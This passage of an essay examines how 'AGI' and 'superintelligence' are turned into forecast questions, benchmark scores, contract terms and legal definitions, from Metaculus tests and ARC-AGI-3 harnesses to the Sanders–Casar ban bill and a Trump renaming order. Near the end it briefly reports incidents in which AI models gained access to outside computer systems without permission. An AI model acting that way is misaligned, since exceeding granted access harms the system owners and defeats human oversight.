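The 3.9% also leaves out some people who would answer "never". It includes those who think AGI is impossible, but not those who think people could build it and never will. To separate these views, the researcher could ask anyone who gives a probability below 50% to choose their main reason from four answers: the definition is unclear, no machine could meet it, people could build such a machine but won't, or it will take until after 2100.

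A simpler alternative is to ask only for the probability of AGI by 2040, 2060 and 2100. This doesn't assume that AGI will ever exist, and respondents don't have to imagine something they don't expect. But it tells us less about timing. If a respondent answers 1%, 2% and 3%, rounding can hide most of what she thinks about when AGI would come. The two-part question lets her say that AGI is very unlikely but, if it came, would probably come late.

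The forecaster who expects no AGI might answer 3% to the first question and give 2080 as her 50% year in the second. The researcher can then multiply 0.03 by 0.5 and record that the forecaster gives AGI a 1.5% chance of existing by 2080.

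## Forecasts settled by a test or by people's verdict

A survey researcher can record that forecaster's 1.5% without finding out whether she was right, but a forecasting platform has to settle its questions, and "Does AGI exist?" would be hard to settle. So question writers substitute something easier to check, usually a test that a system might pass or a verdict that certain people might reach. Neither substitute assumes that AGI exists, or even that the idea makes sense. But the forecast is then about the test or verdict, while most readers want to know about AGI.

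### The tests behind two Metaculus questions

In 2020 Metaculus opened one question about when the first "weakly general AI system" would appear and another about the first "general AI system". Each question replaces the term with four tests that a single system has to pass. In the table, the weaker system's tests come from Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an earlier version of the first question. The stronger system's tests come from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money prediction market that copies the Metaculus criteria.

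| Area | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for programs that chat like people | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
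| Problem solving | Match the 75th percentile of students in the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, with one answer to each |
| Learning and action | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, using robotic equipment |

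The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its answer to an exam question. This requirement is meant to exclude four separate programs presented as one system.

Metaculus now uses the tests in its weaker question to define "weakly general AI", but an earlier version of the question used the same tests to define "an artificial general intelligence". The new title is more modest, but forecasters who read the criteria had no reason to change their dates, because a system still had to do the same things. Journalists who read only the title would have had to report the forecast differently.

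In 2026 Metaculus listed a median date of September 2027 for the weaker system, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2026 to November 2029. For the stronger system, the median was November 2030 and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,800 people had answered one question and 1,900 the other.

Such forecasts are easy to misreport. When the median forecast for the weaker system was January 2026, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* described a system that could pass four tests as "human-like AI". The Decoder also wrote that a weakly general system should manage all the tasks that a typical graduate finds easy. Metaculus had written nearly the reverse, that a typical graduate would find all the tests easy. A system could therefore pass the tests and still fail at other tasks that graduates find easy.

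### Where "never" goes on a scale of dates

On both questions, forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates and can put some of it after the last date. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) put 1.7% after December 2199. In August 2025, those on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) put 2.3% after the start of 2200. These percentages cover both a system that arrives in 2250 and one that never arrives. If no system passes in time, Metaculus would settle the question as "later than the last date", as it did for a question about a SpaceX booster that hadn't flown by the end of its range.

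Forecasters who think that a suitable system already exists can also enter a past date on the scale, because the date that counts is when somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if judges accept it only later.

Forecasters can answer these questions without assuming that general AI will arrive, even though the questions begin with "When will the first". But the 1.7% is a poor guide to how many people doubt that it will. LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that the panel would not agree by 2100 that AGI exists. The difference may be partly because the tests require less than LEAP's definition. Sceptics also have little reason to take part, since anyone who answers "never" would not be scored until 2199.

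A scale can work less well when forecasters have to supply a year for a fixed probability. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with a good record on shorter-term questions, asked eight of its members when the chance of AGI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Two answered "N/A" for 90% because they put the total probability of AGI between 80% and 90%, since they thought a catastrophe might prevent it from ever arriving. The published mean year for 90%, 2164, excludes these two answers. The median of the other six is 2160, but the median of all eight is 2225 if "N/A" counts as later than any year.

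Traders on Manifold's *AGI When?* disagreed about what the last option covered. One had bet everything on AGI arriving after 2025, then worried about losing it all if the answer was 2051 or later. Another assumed that the final year included all later years. Labeling the last option "2049, later or never" would have prevented the argument.

### When Metaculus cancels a question

Metaculus has two ways to close a question without scoring anybody. It resolves a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened. It "annuls" a question when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them, for example because one of its key assumptions turned out to be false. Until April 2023 it called both outcomes "ambiguous".

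The failure to ever build a general AI system isn't grounds for annulling either of the two main questions, because the scale already covers that outcome. Other questions on the Metaculus list depend on AGI arriving. Forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct "five years after AGI", and an 87% chance that the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a for-profit company. If AGI never arrives, the general rule would be to annul such a question unless its criteria specify another outcome, much as a judge who follows Strawson would return the stakes on a bet about the first AGI system.

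Metaculus makes the assumption explicit in what it calls a conditional pair. The writer chooses a yes-or-no "parent" question and asks for the probability of a second event, first if the parent resolves "yes" and then if it resolves "no". When the parent resolves, the site annuls the half that assumed the wrong answer. If the parent were "Will an AI system pass these tests by 2040?", a sceptic could forecast both halves and would lose nothing on the "yes" half if no system passed.

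Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) is about the wait for superintelligence. "Never" here means only that superintelligence doesn't follow weak AGI. In one version, forecasters gave a 12.1% chance to a wait of more than 600 months, which includes the possibility that it never comes.

The median wait for superintelligence on the 2026 Metaculus list was 28.1 months. Counted from September 2027, it ends in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first "general AI system". Medians can't be added like this, and only 357 people forecast the wait. The three headlines together still seem to put superintelligence before general AI, probably because "weak AGI", "general AI" and "superintelligent AI" name different sets of criteria rather than three points on a single scale.

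The same list includes a question about when, "if ever", somebody will launch a project towards AGI on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes. The titles of the main questions could usefully include "if ever" too.

### Passing without being AGI, and being AGI without passing

Anyone can read the Metaculus criteria, so a company could train a system specifically for those four tests. The system might pass them and still be useless at running a warehouse or planning a wedding. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves yes if its author doesn't feel comfortable calling the system that settles the stronger question "AGI". The author worries that the system could be a rigid model that can't develop new abilities of its own. Traders put the chance of a yes at 76%, but the market is too small for that figure to mean much.

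A system can also be AGI and fail a forecasting question's test, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. The weaker question allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data, and a company that trains its models on much of the public internet probably exceeds that limit without noticing. The stronger question requires a system to build a model car. Hendrycks and colleagues test only cognitive abilities, so a system could get full marks on their test without knowing how to use a robot arm.

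Somebody also has to run the tests. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament faced a similar list, again including *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that one team doubted any laboratory would aim for exactly those four abilities. The team thought the criteria might not be met until a much more capable system met them as a by-product, and that even then the game might not be anyone's priority.

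A system could be an AGI and still fail a Turing test. A commenter on the Manifold market pointed out that judges could easily identify an AGI that developers had trained always to tell the truth. Samotsvety used an adversarial Turing test as its definition and conceded that judges might still be able to unmask AGI long after it had become highly capable and valuable. Samotsvety therefore told its forecasters to follow the definition "in spirit". That avoids silly results, but each forecaster then has to decide what the spirit is, so two people who give the same year may again mean different things.

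A market can use a better definition of AGI but change the score it requires. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses the ten-ability score but sets the pass mark at 95%, where Hendrycks and colleagues require 100%. A system with full marks for nine abilities and 60% for storing memories would score 96%, which is enough to settle the market but not to meet the definition named in its title.

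More detailed criteria reduce arguments about what happened, but they can also take a question further from what its title suggests. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* wrote that Metaculus questions quite often have an answer that seems clear to most people but officially resolve differently because of a technicality.

The tests still rely partly on human judgement. The stronger question can also resolve on a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers, or on a majority vote of three people, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. Under the criteria that Manifold copied, Metaculus staff decide whether a Turing test was well designed.

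### One model, one test, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is the third set of Chollet's puzzles, in which a system has to work out how an unfamiliar interactive environment behaves. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day.

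A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls the information available to the model at each step. The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and which the foundation uses for comparisons. The 99.9% came from a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The answer to a forecasting question such as "Will an AI system score 95% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?" would have depended on the harness, which the question doesn't mention.

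A model can be tested with the software its company normally supplies or with the same software as other models, and both scores measure something real. There is a case for counting the company's software, because customers buy it together with the model, and people also solve puzzles with notes and sketches. But comparing the models themselves requires keeping the software the same. The question writer must choose which score will settle the forecast before anyone knows the results.

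OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, and the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* ran an article headlined "AGI has arrived", in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, which is consistent with the test's purpose. The 24% score on an earlier set of puzzles had seemed to be one reason to deny that a system was AGI. A near-perfect score removes that reason, but it doesn't show that the system can remember a conversation or do most paid work, which other definitions require.

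### Whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists

A question writer can also let a person's verdict, instead of a test, settle a forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, whose definition of superintelligence many later writers use, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar gives the median answers from the minority of participants who answered this question.

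| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12–15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A forecaster can answer without having a definition of AGI, or even while thinking that the term is nonsense, so long as she has a view on what Bostrom will say. But her answer mixes her view of AI with her view of Bostrom:

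P(affirms) = P(AGI) × P(affirms | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(affirms | no AGI)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI, as she understands it, a 10% chance by 2050, and thinks there is a 95% chance that Bostrom would acknowledge it. If she also thinks there is a 12% chance that he would announce AGI even if nothing met her standard, her forecast that he will announce it comes to about 20%. Another forecaster could reach 20% by giving AGI a 20% chance and trusting Bostrom's judgment completely. Readers can't tell these two views apart from the published figure. Bostrom was born in 1973, so a question that runs to 2100 also needs a rule for who takes over from him.

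Other answers from the tournament suggest that the choice of substitute mattered, since both superforecasters and experts seem to have expected a machine to pass the tests some years before it persuaded Bostrom. Superforecasters expected a system to pass the four tests that include *Montezuma's Revenge* by 2060. If their probability for Bostrom's verdict rose in a straight line between 2050 and 2100, it would reach 50% around 2077. For the experts, the two dates are 2046 and about 2056.

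After the tournament, the organisers asked participants directly for the probability of AGI by 2070. They described AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a comparably deep change to the economy. The median superforecaster gave 13%. In Hadshar's comparison, superforecasters who answered both surveys had given a 21% chance that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050, a deadline twenty years earlier. Experts gave 25% for AGI by 2070 and 45.5% for Bostrom's verdict by 2050. The simplest explanation is that they expected Bostrom to apply a lower standard than full replacement of human labour. But many more people answered the later survey, they answered alone, and nobody rewarded them for accuracy, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

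The same survey allows a cleaner comparison, because it asked about one outcome with and without the name "transformative AI". It defined the term as any scenario in which the world economy in some year is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. The experts' median probability was 16% for "transformative AI" by 2070, but 10% for the growth alone by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. People apparently responded to the words "transformative AI" as well as to the definition. Forecasters may likewise respond to the word "AGI" in the title of a question, as well as to the four tests listed below it.

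Other questions are settled by a group's opinion. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* refers to the Metaculus forecast, but its result depends on whether "industry experts" agree, and one user declined to bet because he considered those experts biased. Another Manifold market depends on a monthly poll that asks users whether weak AGI exists and deliberately doesn't define AGI. Its creator thought a community's consensus less arbitrary than criteria chosen by one person. That may be true, but a majority could come to answer yes because users had begun to use the term more loosely, even if what AI can do hadn't changed.

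### Slow, moderate or rapid progress

LEAP, the institute's regular expert survey, also turned a question about AI into a question about a verdict. Besides its question about when the panel would agree that AGI exists, it described three ways AI might look at the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and household robots can make coffee, though not as fast as people.
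- The moderate scenario lies between the other two.
- In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops cures for cancer.

Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the progress made. The average expert predicted 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one.

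Critics objected that the form had no "none of these" option. They thought even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, which left no answer for someone who expected much less. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the "best matching" scenario, so "slow" included any outcome with less progress than the slow scenario describes, and "rapid" included any outcome with more than the rapid scenario describes. The author added that more options would have lengthened an already long survey, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

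The reply shows that a sceptic could answer the question consistently, but it doesn't make the slow scenario a minimum. The 28% covers both worlds in which AI hardly improves and worlds in which robots make the coffee, and a reader can't tell how much of it belongs to each. Calling the scenario "slow" may also have led some panellists to assume, without anyone saying so, that this much progress was the least they should expect. Adding a fourth option, "less progress than any of these", would have solved both problems in one line.

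The institute also made a mistake in reporting the answers. Its report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the experts had predicted a share of votes. The two can differ widely. A pollster who is almost certain that a party will win 30% of the vote may think it has little chance of winning the election.

Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she expects is:

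0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

The institute scores answers by the square of the error, so 26% is her best answer. If it scored them by the size of the error, her best answer would be 10%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Her actual probability of rapid progress, 20%, is not the best answer under either rule.

A panellist's answer alone isn't enough to work out how likely they think rapid progress is. With the same expectations about the panel, an answer of 23% implies a 16% chance of rapid progress. If a panellist instead expects the shares to be 70% and 5%, the same 23% implies a 28% chance. Some panellists may also have answered the simpler question by mistake, as one superforecaster later said he had.

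By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The corrected sentence is true, but the probabilities are still unknown because nobody asked for them.

### What scoring can and can't justify

The institute defends such questions on the grounds that somebody can eventually score them, because a vote produces a number. If it had asked only for the probability of rapid progress, people might still disagree in 2030 about whether progress had been rapid, and nobody would learn which experts to trust. One author also gave the example of a panellist who will say "rapid" whatever happens. His own vote carries no information, but he may still predict his colleagues' votes well.

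This is a good reason to include the question. Judging in 2030 what AI can do in 2030 should be much easier than forecasting it, so a panellist who understands AI will often predict the vote well. But knowing the panel also helps a panellist score well. In 2025, some people already believed that the slow scenario had arrived, while others thought it very ambitious. If the panel is still as divided in 2030, a high score will partly reflect a good sense of what colleagues think.

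Scoring gives less reason to trust a forecast when the deadline is far away. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament couldn't wait until 2100 for a reward, so for long-range questions the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Forecasters on the Bostrom question were therefore predicting other forecasters' predictions of a philosopher's opinion. Careful reasoning about AI may well still be the best strategy, but the distant deadline doesn't make the scoring a better check on accuracy.

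A survey can ask both a question that can be scored and one that reveals what experts think. One critic of the LEAP question suggested asking each expert for the probability of each scenario, then the probability that the panel will choose it, and then the share of the panel that would choose it if it happened. The first answer gives the expert's opinion, the second can be scored, and the third shows how far she trusts the panel. The same approach would work for Bostrom, or for a set of tests.

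### How to report the result

An accurate report of such a forecast has to name the test or the judge, because the forecasters were predicting that test's result or that judge's verdict. It also has to give the forecast's date and any condition that could change the answer, such as a harness or a limited choice of scenarios.

| Misleading | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Forecasters expect weak AGI in 2027. | In 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for a single AI system to pass four set tests, including a Turing test and a video game, was September 2027. |
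| AI scores 99.9% on a test of AGI. | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with OpenAI's own context-management features, and 62.7% with the software used to compare all companies' models. |
| Superforecasters see a 21% chance of AGI by 2050. | In 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. |
| Experts give rapid AI progress a 23% chance. | The average expert predicted that 23% of a panel would choose "rapid" as the best match from three descriptions of AI in 2030. |

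The accurate versions are longer, so a headline may fit only part of one. "AI could pass four tests by 2027" is almost as short as "AGI could arrive by 2027", and it prompts readers to ask which tests.

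## Laws, contracts and declarations that use the words

A law or contract that mentions AGI or superintelligence can keep imposing duties on people for decades, even if nothing ever fits those terms. The effect in that case depends on the kind of rule, as four invented examples show.

| Rule | If nobody ever builds an AGI system |
|---|---|
| No company may build an AGI system. | Nobody breaks the rule. |
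| Whoever owns an AGI system must register it. | The register stays empty. |
| The ministry must prepare for AGI. | The ministry spends money on preparations every year. |
| The licence lasts until somebody builds an AGI system. | The licence never ends. |

Logicians would write the registration rule as ∀x (Ax → Rx), which is true if nothing is an AGI system. In that case, the ban is also trivially obeyed. Someone who is sure that AGI will never exist therefore has little to lose by voting for the first two rules. She should object to paying for the third, but would be glad to hold the licence in the fourth.

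Real texts often mix these kinds of rule, and some avoid the difficulty by not mentioning AGI at all.

### Rules that measure something else

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models". A model qualifies if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as models on sale in 2024 already could. The strictest duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

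The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The most advanced model always matches itself, so something fits this definition as long as any general-purpose model exists. Legislators avoided a term that might apply to nothing by comparing models with each other instead of with people. But some model would still meet the definition if AI had stopped improving in 2024, so a model meeting it is no evidence that AGI is near.

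California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), known as SB 53, places its heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Determining whether a company qualifies requires no opinion on AGI. A 2026 presidential order takes a similar approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order's plan for a voluntary framework under which companies would disclose "covered frontier models" to the government.

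Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed threshold may eventually miss a dangerous model. Legislators can let officials change the threshold, but then officials decide whom the law covers.

### A bill that defines superintelligence and regulates something else

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal define superintelligence but use computing power for most of the work in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under their definition, "artificial superintelligence" is AI that can enable a device or software to do all of the following:

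- operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives;
- match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
- "potentially exhibit the capacity" to modify itself in ways that "could plausibly" escape human control, at great risk to humanity.

This is easier to satisfy than Bostrom's definition, which requires a machine to be much smarter than the best human brains rather than only match people. The third part is easier still, because a system needs only a potential capacity to do something that could plausibly defeat human control. The definition also covers AI that "can easily be modified" to have all three characteristics, so a model on sale today could count as superintelligence if somebody could easily modify it in that way.

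The definition hardly matters to the companies the bill would regulate, because their duties depend on the amount of computation used in training and would apply even if superintelligence were impossible. Anyone who develops a system with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and internal parameters. A company that refused could not release the system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

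The department's own duties would also apply whether or not anything ever fitted the definition. It would have to send Congress a plan for overseeing advanced AI within 360 days and update it at least once a year until the programme ended, which would happen after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Congress would therefore receive a plan and about six updates. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new funding, so the department would have to find the money and staff elsewhere.

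One duty does depend on superintelligence. The department would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation, "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise". Superintelligence could seem likely to arise and never do so, so officials could properly carry out this duty even if nobody ever built it.

The bill's opening assumes more than its duties do. It expresses the view that the country needs a testing programme "as artificial intelligence advances toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". The word "as" presupposes that AI is advancing toward those capabilities, but not that it will reach them. A senator who doubted that AI is advancing toward them could still support the programme, because the sentence imposes no duty on anyone.

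LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows that by June 2026 the bill had got no further than the committee that received it in September 2025.

### Two proposed bans

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, released it on 22 October 2025 and later reported almost 65,000 signatures. An accompanying paragraph states that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This gives the word a meaning without implying that such a system exists.

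If nobody ever builds superintelligence, whether companies have obeyed the ban depends on what "development" means. If it means only finishing a superintelligent system, no company will have broken the ban. If it also includes the work along the way, a company could break the ban for twenty years without producing such a system. A signatory writing in Asia Times takes it the second way, describing the statement as a call for research on superintelligence to stop.

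The condition for lifting the ban could also become impossible to meet. The statement requires "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as well as strong public support. If scientists eventually agreed that superintelligence is impossible, they would agree that it won't be done at all, so on a literal reading the ban would be permanent. A permanent ban on research could stop useful work, although a ban covering only finished systems would have no effect in that case. Changing "will be done safely" to "would be safe if anyone did it" would solve the problem.

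In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence with criminal penalties. Their short summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that wording in early September. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a later version, from 23 September, which covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also include AI capable of disempowering humanity, whatever else it can do.

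Changing "match" to "exceed" could determine whether the ban applies to any existing system. Chen and colleagues believe that current language models already have human-level intelligence, so they might conclude that products on the market met the earlier definition. Under that reading, the bill's new federal agency, which would have to supervise the "destruction of artificial superintelligence", could have started with those products. A reader who thinks current models fall well short of human intelligence would expect the ban to cover no existing system.

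The bill would affect companies even if superintelligence never existed. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version would pause work on systems whose training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold. The pause would last until the new agency was fully staffed and had established safety rules. The bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence.

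The summary by Sanders and Casar proposes penalties, including up to 20 years in prison, for anyone who "attempts to violate" the ban. If the law followed that wording, an engineer could go to prison for trying to build a banned machine even if it were impossible to build.

In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, the House and Senate versions were both still in committee.

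### A right that lasts until AGI

OpenAI's board could originally cut off Microsoft's rights to new technology by declaring AGI. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare it early, and Microsoft a reason to hope that OpenAI never would. Aguilera Briones argues that such an interest makes a definition less suitable as a public standard, though not false, just as people would distrust a safety standard written by the company it regulates.

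OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, with no fixed end date.

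The end of the payments thus depended on the panel's verdict, not on AGI itself. The payments would have continued if OpenAI had built AGI and told nobody, and they would have stopped if the panel had mistakenly verified a system that wasn't AGI. The panel would still have needed to settle on a definition.

A payment that continues until AGI is worth much more to someone who thinks AGI will never come. Suppose a contract pays $1 million a year until a panel verifies AGI. Let r be the discount rate, which measures how much less a payment is worth the longer someone has to wait for it, and let h be the yearly rate at which the panel might verify AGI. If both are constant, the contract is worth:

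V = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> e<sup>−(r+h)t</sup> dt = 1 / (r + h)

in millions of dollars. The table uses a discount rate of 5%, and compares this contract with one that also ends after five years if the panel hasn't verified AGI by then.

| Yearly rate of verifying AGI | Value with no final date | Value with a five-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (never) | $20 million | $4.4 million |
| 5% | $10 million | $3.9 million |
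| 20% | $4 million | $2.9 million |

The contract is worth five times as much to the person in the first row as to the person in the last if it has no end date, but only about one and a half times as much with the five-year limit. Two companies that disagree about AGI could therefore agree on a price more easily if the contract had a fixed end date.

OpenAI and Microsoft eventually chose fixed dates. Under changes they announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a total limit, regardless of how OpenAI's technology develops. Microsoft's licence for OpenAI's models and products lasts until 2032. A declaration of AGI no longer ends the payments or the licence. The companies may still disagree about what AGI is, but much less money depends on the definition.

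### A new name for artificial intelligence

In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in new official documents other than statutes. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing statute. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) summarises the statutory definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The new term therefore covers existing software, such as programs that recommend films.

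This definition is a stipulation, so pointing out that the film program isn't very clever doesn't refute it. It also guarantees that the term applies to something, since the statute covers software that people use every day. We can't infer from this whether superintelligence in Bostrom's sense exists. Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was giving an existing term of art a new use.

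The order's first section also claims that the capabilities of today's leading AI systems "increasingly represent" a "new era of Super Intelligence". A White House fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, goes further and claims that the name "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today". Someone could accept the order's definition as a rule for government wording and still reject both claims.

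The two parts of the order may conflict. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities in the first section. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most capable systems, the film program would no longer qualify, and agencies ordered not to use "artificial intelligence" would need another name for it. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that only Congress can change the statutory definition. Changing it could alter which products fall under every law that relies on it.

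On the day Trump signed the order, he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its commitments, which apply to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". They include internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, outside audits and oversight by an independent committee of the board. None of these commitments depends on whether a model is superintelligent, so replacing "Super Intelligence" with "Artificial Intelligence" in the title would not change them. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

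The United States and China used different names for the talks they agreed to hold that month. The United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If "Super Intelligence" is only Trump's name for AI, both names describe the same subject. If it has its older meaning, the American name suggests talks about machines far beyond human ability rather than AI in general. Diplomats can discuss either subject whether or not such machines ever exist, but the two sides may prepare to discuss different things.

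The new name has already made it harder to tell how much Trump and Casar disagree. Common Dreams reports that Trump told the United Nations on 22 September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Casar, whose bill would ban superintelligence, replied that it could kill countless people and that Trump wanted to encourage it. The order's definition includes film recommendations, so a government could encourage superintelligence in that sense while banning the machines Casar fears. Trump and Casar do disagree about regulation, since Trump also said he wouldn't rein the technology in.

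### Whether official use makes arrival seem settled

*Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus. People who want different things appear to share a goal, so they have less reason to discuss which goals are worth pursuing. Official documents could make this worse. If a government has a plan for AGI, citizens may assume someone competent has established that AGI is coming, when officials may only have copied the word from a company. This would be a form of what Lewis called accommodation.

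There is some evidence that names influence what people expect. For example, some experts gave "transformative AI" a higher probability than the economic growth that defined it. Hindustan Times reports that Trump changed the name to try to improve public opinion of AI, at a time when 71% of people in one poll wanted stricter rules. So the government seems to expect the word to affect what people think, though this doesn't show that the word has that effect.

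Some members of the public, however, noticed the assumption and rejected it. After Trump said in November 2026 that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory, critics mocked him. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, the former congressman Adam Kinzinger said he would "immediately disregard" anyone who used it. But these critics follow politics closely and already had a view of Trump, so they aren't good evidence of how the word affects a reader who sees it on a passport form.

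A researcher could test this objection by showing two groups the same government notice, one with "Super Intelligence" and the other with "artificial intelligence", and asking both whether machines already exceed people at most mental work. If the first group said yes more often, that would strongly support the objection. The documents alone show how officials write, but not whether their wording changes what readers believe.

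Those who want governments to act can reply that precaution requires only that something could happen. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that a ban presupposes arrival. But a possibility alone doesn't justify every precaution. If people count only expected costs and benefits, a rule is worth having when:

p × L × f > C

Here p is the probability of the disaster without the rule, L is the loss the disaster would cause, f is the share of the expected loss the rule would prevent, and C is the rule's cost. Suppose the loss would be $1 trillion. A register that costs $10 million and prevents 1% of the expected loss is worth having if the probability of disaster is above 0.1%. A pause that costs $100 billion and prevents half the expected loss is worth having only if the probability is above 20%. Someone who thinks the probability is 5% should support the register and oppose the pause,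 even though she thinks superintelligence is possible.

The main evidence for a substantial probability is expert opinion, such as the answers about human extinction in the AI Impacts survey. These answers are judgments about something nobody has observed, and they changed with the wording of the question. A sceptic can reasonably give them less weight than a hydrologist's records of past floods.

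Sanders's office has more direct evidence that AI can be dangerous. MeriTalk reports that the office cited recent incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained access to outside computer systems without permission. These incidents are a good reason to regulate existing models whether or not superintelligence is possible. They are weaker evidence that anyone will build a superintelligent system, since a program can break into a computer without being better than people at most other things.

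### One provision rewritten

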